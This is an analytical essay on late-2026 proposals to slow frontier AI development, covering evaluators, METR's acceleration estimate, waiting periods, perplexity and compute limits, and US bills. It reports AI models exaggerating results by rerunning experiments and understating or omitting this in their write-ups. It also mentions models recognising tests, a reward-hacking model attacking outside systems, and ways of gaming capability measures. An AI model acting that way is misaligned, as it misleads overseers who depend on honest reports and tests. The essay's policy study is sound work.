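In July, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatories by September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing down together.

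The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, so the statement is hard to dismiss as one company's marketing. But a company risks little by asking for tools it might never have to use. Some signatories added comments. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

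In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed slowing development in three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that the steps didn't have to happen strictly in that order.

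### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants evaluators embedded in AI companies, with much the same access as employees. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Evaluators slow development indirectly, by giving each company a reason to believe that its rivals are really waiting. In a trust dilemma, that belief makes waiting worthwhile.

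Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. In October it gave six METR staff employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. METR began a separate study of Anthropic's research in August, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence. In November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined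 to provide the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but she accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Redaction may be less of a problem for verifying a pause than for a study of this kind. METR has to discuss a company's methods to explain how fast it is improving its models, while an evaluator checking for a forbidden training run only has to report whether one has started. The company would have much less reason to redact that answer, though rivals would still have to trust the evaluator.

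### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The case for acting soon depends on whether AI is already accelerating its own development. Until November, most of the evidence came from the companies' own figures, such as the share of code that Claude writes. METR's study is more useful because it measured how quickly the models improve.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also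 found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Tasks with clear answers are also the easiest to train on, so the models may be improving more slowly at messier work. But people who see only public models may underestimate the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

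Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusions, according to White. Its safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Anthropic reaches when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

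METR's estimate surprised even forecasters who had expected rapid progress. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, that figure had less than a 4% chance for November 2026 in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that in 2027, unless companies slow down, a company will be able to do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers working without AI. This forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, so it is not independent evidence that the estimate is right.

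### Epoch AI's test

A test that Epoch AI reported in October points to slower progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with self-distillation policy optimisation, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published this method, but neither model had seen their paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

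GPT-5.6 Sol found a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for training time and excluding improvements from outside the task. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention them.

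Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of the human method, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks.

The two findings are compatible, because AI can double a company's speed without being able to run a project alone. METR measured a company in which people choose the direction and AI does much of the work, whereas Epoch AI asked models to run a whole project by themselves. Epoch AI tested only one innovation, with far less computing power than a frontier company has, so its result is weak evidence about how long models will remain unable to do this. It does suggest that, as of autumn 2026, there was still time for a rule meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The exaggerated write-ups are a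 reason to want such a rule, because developers who hand more research to AI will have to check more results that look better than they are.

### The five principles

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, the same day OpenAI's leaders proposed their limits on capabilities. He wants a US law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

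The first two steps would add checks where developers now proceed without them. Under the plan, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then examine the model. The government could block public release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This power could halt development rather than just slow it, but only at the company concerned. It would also depend on tests, which models can increasingly detect.

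The most original part of the plan is a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. He compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The wait is meant to give testers time to find a model's faults before the model can pass them on to its successor. It also limits how many generations can each help build the next in a year, to at most about six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

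On pacing, the last principle, Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. With a cap, nobody would have to judge whether a particular model is safe, which Lifland thinks nobody can yet do without contested judgement calls. However, a cap would slow careful companies as much as careless ones.

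### What the waits would buy

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment that applies only to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company's other measure, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, was not prompted by a security incident.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would total 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. Häggström considers this optimistic, since there may be fewer than six generations left and research would continue during the waits. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would total 360 to 540 days.

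Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. They found much shorter delays for the legal wait:

| Measure | Simple sum | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
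| 14-day wait | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 360–540 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland calculated the first two delays, and Gould and Bostock calculated the delay to superintelligence. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All these numbers come from versions of one model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

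The waits delay progress by less than their combined length because research continues during them with the previous model. Suppose AI is doubling the speed of research every six months. A company whose tools are 14 days out of date would then work about 5% slower than with current tools, and one whose tools are 60 days out of date would work about 20% slower. If the doubling took two months, the same waits would slow research by 15% and 50%. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is steady and more as it accelerates, which is how Amodei wants a control rod to work.

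A 60-day wait still adds only about four months, well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, adding a full year would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be even longer, because in Gould and Bostock's results each day of a 60-day wait adds less delay than each day of a 14-day wait. Amodei's proposal would let an agency set a wait that long, but he doesn't ask for one now.

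Fourteen days is also a short time for outsiders to learn much about a model. METR's study of Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. The comparison is rough, because METR studied a whole research programme rather than testing one model.

The rule's effect also depends on its wording. Lifland's estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. But a company that trained many slightly better models might never produce one with "significantly greater capabilities". Deciding what counts as significant may also get harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's own rule depends on what its research is "aimed at", which leaves room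 for safety work that also makes models more capable.

Amodei defends the 14 days as a first small step, and Lifland sees value in practising the method before it matters more. Amodei also calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That describes how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, whereas Lifland estimates how much it delays dangerous AI. If rivals carry on, a delay can use up much of one company's lead while hardly slowing AI development worldwide.

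### Slowing down while speeding up

Anthropic called for a slower pace in the same year that its own pace roughly doubled. Even with its new measures, it is moving much faster than it did in 2025. If it stopped all research for six weeks, which is much more than it has done, and worked at twice its earlier speed for the other 46, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

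Amodei's justification is what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some recruits join because of it, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to run two races, one to safety and one to superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor bargain because the industry's best safety practice is still woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can get others to raise their safety standards without being in the lead, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence.

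Häggström goes further and wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He especially objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait alone. In Lifland's model, such a wait would delay automated research by about two months, which could use up most of a few months' lead. This is a good reason to hold off until a law requires the wait if the main danger is that a less careful company gets ahead, but not if Anthropic's own AI would be just as dangerous.

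Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and gives international coordination little space in the second essay. Lifland objects that he thinks alignment would need many years of slowdown to make the risks that small, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, a slowdown confined to democracies would end with either China ahead or everybody racing again. Amodei includes coordination with China as a step and welcomes the White House's moves towards a shared incident hotline, but he also wants to keep export controls on chips, which help preserve the lead that a domestic slowdown would use up.

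### Commercial interest

A warning that AI is about to build better AI could also attract investors, and Anthropic has had a lot to gain from how people see its technology. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, three days before its report on self-improvement, according to the Miami Herald. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also drew attention to the timing and put the company's reported valuation at close to $1 trillion. Trading began on 19 November, and Amodei's second essay followed 11 days later.

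In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is also suspicious of METR's findings because Anthropic commissioned the study, METR has close ties to the industry, and the public can't see the most useful evidence. These are fair reasons to be cautious about the exact figure but weaker reasons to reject the trend, because METR published results that cut its own estimate to 1.4, and researchers at rival companies had described the same acceleration in July.

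Investors did not seem to regard the November measures as expensive. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors may have judged the delay too small to matter, or expected new rules to hurt Anthropic's competitors more, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit the charge of self-interest. A company seeking regulation for its own protection would probably want one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Large companies could still afford to comply more easily than small ones.

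Anthropic's work for the US government may be a bigger obstacle to the third step. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether a company with that role wants to slow the race or wants the United States to win it.

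### Antitrust law

Amodei's second step requires competitors to coordinate, and he warned in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because of antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits American companies from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement among the leading developers to delay better products could look like a violation. Good intentions would not necessarily protect them, since a cartel can also claim to be acting for the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

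A court might treat a slowdown agreement among AI companies differently from the carmakers' alleged agreement, which delayed a safety technology, because the AI companies would be making time to develop safety technology. But few companies would want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Sharing safety research or test methods is probably less risky than agreeing on when each company may train its next model, though an agreement on training would slow frontier development most.

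A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid the difficulty, because the companies wouldn't need to make a deal with each other. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements. Without such a law or exemption, Anthropic can wait 14 or 90 days on its own, but it can't safely make a longer wait conditional on OpenAI promising to do the same.

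## OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve.

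Altman and Brockman want to keep building smarter AI, but they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier company should promise the same. Constantin reports that they argue shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and that they mention OpenAI's September halt hurt it competitively.

### What the proposal leaves open

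Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, when it would start, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed people.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the technical case eight days earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that he didn't name a first limit or a starting date either. He proposes that companies wait at each limit until they understand their models' behaviour and have better tools to monitor it. They would also agree on common tests and ways to check one another's safety claims. But The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither essay provides for outside checks.

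*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be fair if each company judged its own safeguards, because a commercial developer will usually find a reason to continue. It is less fair to the first limit, which would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI found its newest model harder to monitor in some tests, so an honest judge might already refuse to allow further development.

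### What perplexity measures

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model predicts one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) by giving every possible token a probability. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p1, p2, ..., pN, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + ... + ln pN) / N

Perplexity is *e* raised to this power, and lower is better. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss".

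If a model gives the last three words of "The cat sat on the mat" probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, its log-perplexity is (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.07, and its perplexity is 2.9. On average, it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely words. A better model that gives the same words 90%, 60% and 20% has a log-perplexity of 0.74 and a perplexity of 2.1.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the simple skill of prediction underlies most of what AI can do. In his view, other techniques mostly harness intelligence that a model already gained by learning to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, limiting prediction would also limit the abilities that depend on it.

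### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. For models from GPT-3.5 onwards, it measures it on internal code that it kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main scores. The table also shows what the scores mean if they are in nats per token, which they would be if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

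| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | OpenAI's newest models |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| About 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet reached |

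The differences look small for such large changes in ability. Nobody knows how to predict which ability will appear at which score, as Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published its graph. Pachocki's expectation for 0.68–0.70 is therefore an extrapolation. Companies choosing a limit would have the same difficulty MIRI had with training compute.

They may not have long to choose. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 after almost three years. Scores then improved steeply in 2026. The improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 would be less than half as large as the one from GPT-4 to 0.76. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

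Pachocki notes that letting a model reason at length before it answers can make it much more useful without lowering its perplexity, so he wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". OpenAI also admits that its test uses a small amount of data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but can't rule it out. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens.

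Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but OpenAI hasn't published a human score on its perplexity test. Even if it had, a person's skill at predicting the next token would reveal little about their skill as an engineer or scientist. Someone would still have to decide how a score of, for example, 0.70 relates to human ability.

### Kaplan's reply

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own scores, and it did so on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and offered to work on shared measures. He shares the aim of preventing recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees three problems with basing a limit on perplexity.

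The first is that perplexity measures only pre-training. It misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's own capability scores:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
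| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, but most are internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for this limitation to matter much, but Anthropic's index would be a poor basis for a rule that binds its rivals.

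Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure by changing how they train or test a model to make its loss look worse without reducing its real ability. For example, if a model has a loss of 0.76, its developer could teach it to give the right token only a 1% chance at one position in every fifty. Its loss would rise to about 0.84, which would hide much of the progress since GPT-4. If those positions were unimportant, such as the spacing in computer code, the model would be about as useful as before.

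Perplexity can mislead even when nobody cheats, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. For example, suppose two models repeatedly choose between two options. One is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.325. The other is right 93% of the time but always 99% confident, which gives a slightly worse log-perplexity of 0.332.

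Third, Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This fits Anthropic's experiment in which a model trained on tasks that allowed cheating later attacked outside systems. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. If they did, capabilities could jump when the limit rose, as with a compute overhang.

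### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

Kaplan's first objection proves that models could keep improving under a perplexity limit, but not how quickly. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the rate from 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's public index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. Reinforcement learning and other later improvements would therefore have sustained progress at about half the usual speed (plausibly 35% to 75%) under a perplexity limit.

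If superintelligence were two years away at the present pace, halving the speed would add about two years. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait after each model to add only about four months. But Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. He also treats it as the most a limit could achieve, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else.

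OpenAI's history gives some support to both Kaplan and Pachocki. Reinforcement learning greatly improved models with roughly GPT-4's perplexity, which supports Kaplan. But models began producing groundbreaking mathematics only once perplexity reached about 0.76, as Pachocki would expect if later training mostly draws on abilities a model already has. This evidence is hard to interpret because OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning over the same period.

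### Three possible triggers for a halt

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks companies could combine these measurements with the waiting period that Amodei wants after each new model. The measurements would cover much of what perplexity misses, but only once a model is finished, which is too late for a halt meant to prevent a dangerous model from being built.

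Training compute gives the earliest trigger. A developer has to reserve chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins. An outsider could check the figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran, at least at a declared site. But compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosing that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A trigger at 10^26 FLOP would have missed those models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that new laws relied too heavily on the idea that progress comes from ever larger pre-training runs.

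A compute limit could instead cover all the work a company does to improve its models, including reinforcement learning. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what every chip is doing and let outsiders audit the records. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20%. They concede that basic logs would be too easy to falsify, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Deciding what counts as capabilities research is harder. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose including doubtful cases, because a company could otherwise relabel its work.

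Perplexity is available slightly later than compute but is more informative. Developers can measure it throughout pre-training and stop a run before it crosses a limit. Unlike compute, it also reflects improvements in algorithms. But outsiders can't check it properly while each company tests its models on its own private code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, not their heights.

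Much of that problem has a technical solution. Suppose a model's total log-perplexity on a 100-character passage is 20. The score per token is 0.8 if the developer splits the passage into 25 tokens and 1.0 if it splits it into 20, but the score per character is 0.2 either way. Ivanov made a similar correction and used text newer than any of the models' training data. Embedded evaluators could do the same inside each company, using text the company hadn't seen. They would also need to inspect the training code for tricks that inflate the score.

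Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what people fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices simulate steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. Testers can examine unfinished versions of a model, but a version that hasn't had reinforcement learning may reveal little about how the model will later act as an agent. Evaluators with enough access could repeat the tests, although a good result would mean less if the model recognised that it was being tested. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has warned that these tests are not on track to play the role policymakers expect. Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

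| Trigger | What it can detect before training ends | How outsiders could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | The size of a run, before it starts | Count chips and hours; audit logs |
| Perplexity | Gains from pre-training, while it is under way | Test the model on fresh shared text; inspect training code |
| Dangerous abilities | Some abilities, in unfinished versions | Repeat the tests with full access to the model |

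The three would work better together than separately. Evaluators could get involved before a large planned run begins, pre-training could pause at a perplexity limit until they had examined the model, and work could stop altogether after a dangerous result at any stage. The rules would have to cover models that companies never release. Kaplan's data include three such models, and *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) notes that one scores 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model.

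## What Washington, Beijing, London and the United Nations have done

The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed would bind unwilling rivals only if governments enforced them. By early December 2026, no government had ordered a pause on frontier development or agreed to one with another government. A bill in the US Congress came closest, but it would apply only in the United States. Leaders elsewhere mostly asked for human control over AI, shared tests and prompt reports of incidents, most of which developers could provide without pausing.

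### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would impose a permanent ban and a temporary pause.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the permanent ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion is close to MIRI's definition and just as hard to test safely. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the first threshold lower, at systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some current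 models might already do.

The temporary pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times MIRI's highest limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could reach that in about 28 hours. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used 50 times as many operations, so companies could not train new models at that scale but could still train smaller ones. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a run just under the threshold would match today's largest in about three and a half years.

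The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, whether or not anyone had learned how to align a more capable model. A president could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

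The sponsors argue that the bill only holds companies to promises they have already made. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that Anthropic said in 2023 it would pause scaling if its models outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. The bill would take the decision to halt away from the companies.

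The pause proposed by Casar and Sanders would not be coordinated, because American companies would have to stop before any other country agreed to. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without a deal abroad. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't address the worry that China would continue development.

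Some people who take the danger seriously think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but he objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". But several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety division and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

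### The precursor traits

The bill would also outlaw any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

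This part could affect far more AI than the pause. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would ban models that people already use. MIRI's draft is much stricter on training but would let people keep most of those models. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, so he may not intend the broadest reading.

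But most of these traits are matters of degree. Almost any capable language model can write a convincing lie, and almost any coding assistant speeds up AI research a little. A regulator could set a threshold for each trait, but developers would want to know them before risking prison, especially because the criminal penalties, according to Reason, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

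### Narrower bills

In November Casar began to promote a narrower goal, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). On 6 November, the day after METR published its study of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI". He later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this subject would be a high priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would target the process that could make AI development too fast for anyone to supervise, while leaving most AI products alone. But Casar has not yet said what would count as recursive self-improvement. When asked on the podcast how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it.

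The ban's effect would depend on how the bill defined self-improvement. A ban limited to fully autonomous self-improvement, which is how Anthropic uses the term, would change nothing today and might take effect too late. A ban covering any AI that greatly accelerates research would probably stop much of Anthropic's current work. A workable bill would need something in between, such as a limit on how much research AI may do without human approval, or the waiting period between generations that Amodei proposed.

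Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a similar bill. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, his Human Control Over AI Act would ban building self-improving AI until the government had set up safeguards, with criminal penalties for violators. Khanna also wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". His plan is closer than Sanders and Casar's to a halt that lasts until safety is shown, because better safeguards could end the ban.

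Sanders had tried a different approach in March, with a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) went to the Commerce Committee. It would not stop training runs on existing chips, but as a supplement to a pause it could help with the problem Gan identified, that growing compute makes it easier to finish cheating before anyone can respond. It would need a Chinese counterpart to have that effect, because it would slow only American construction.

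### Trump, Johnson and Sacks

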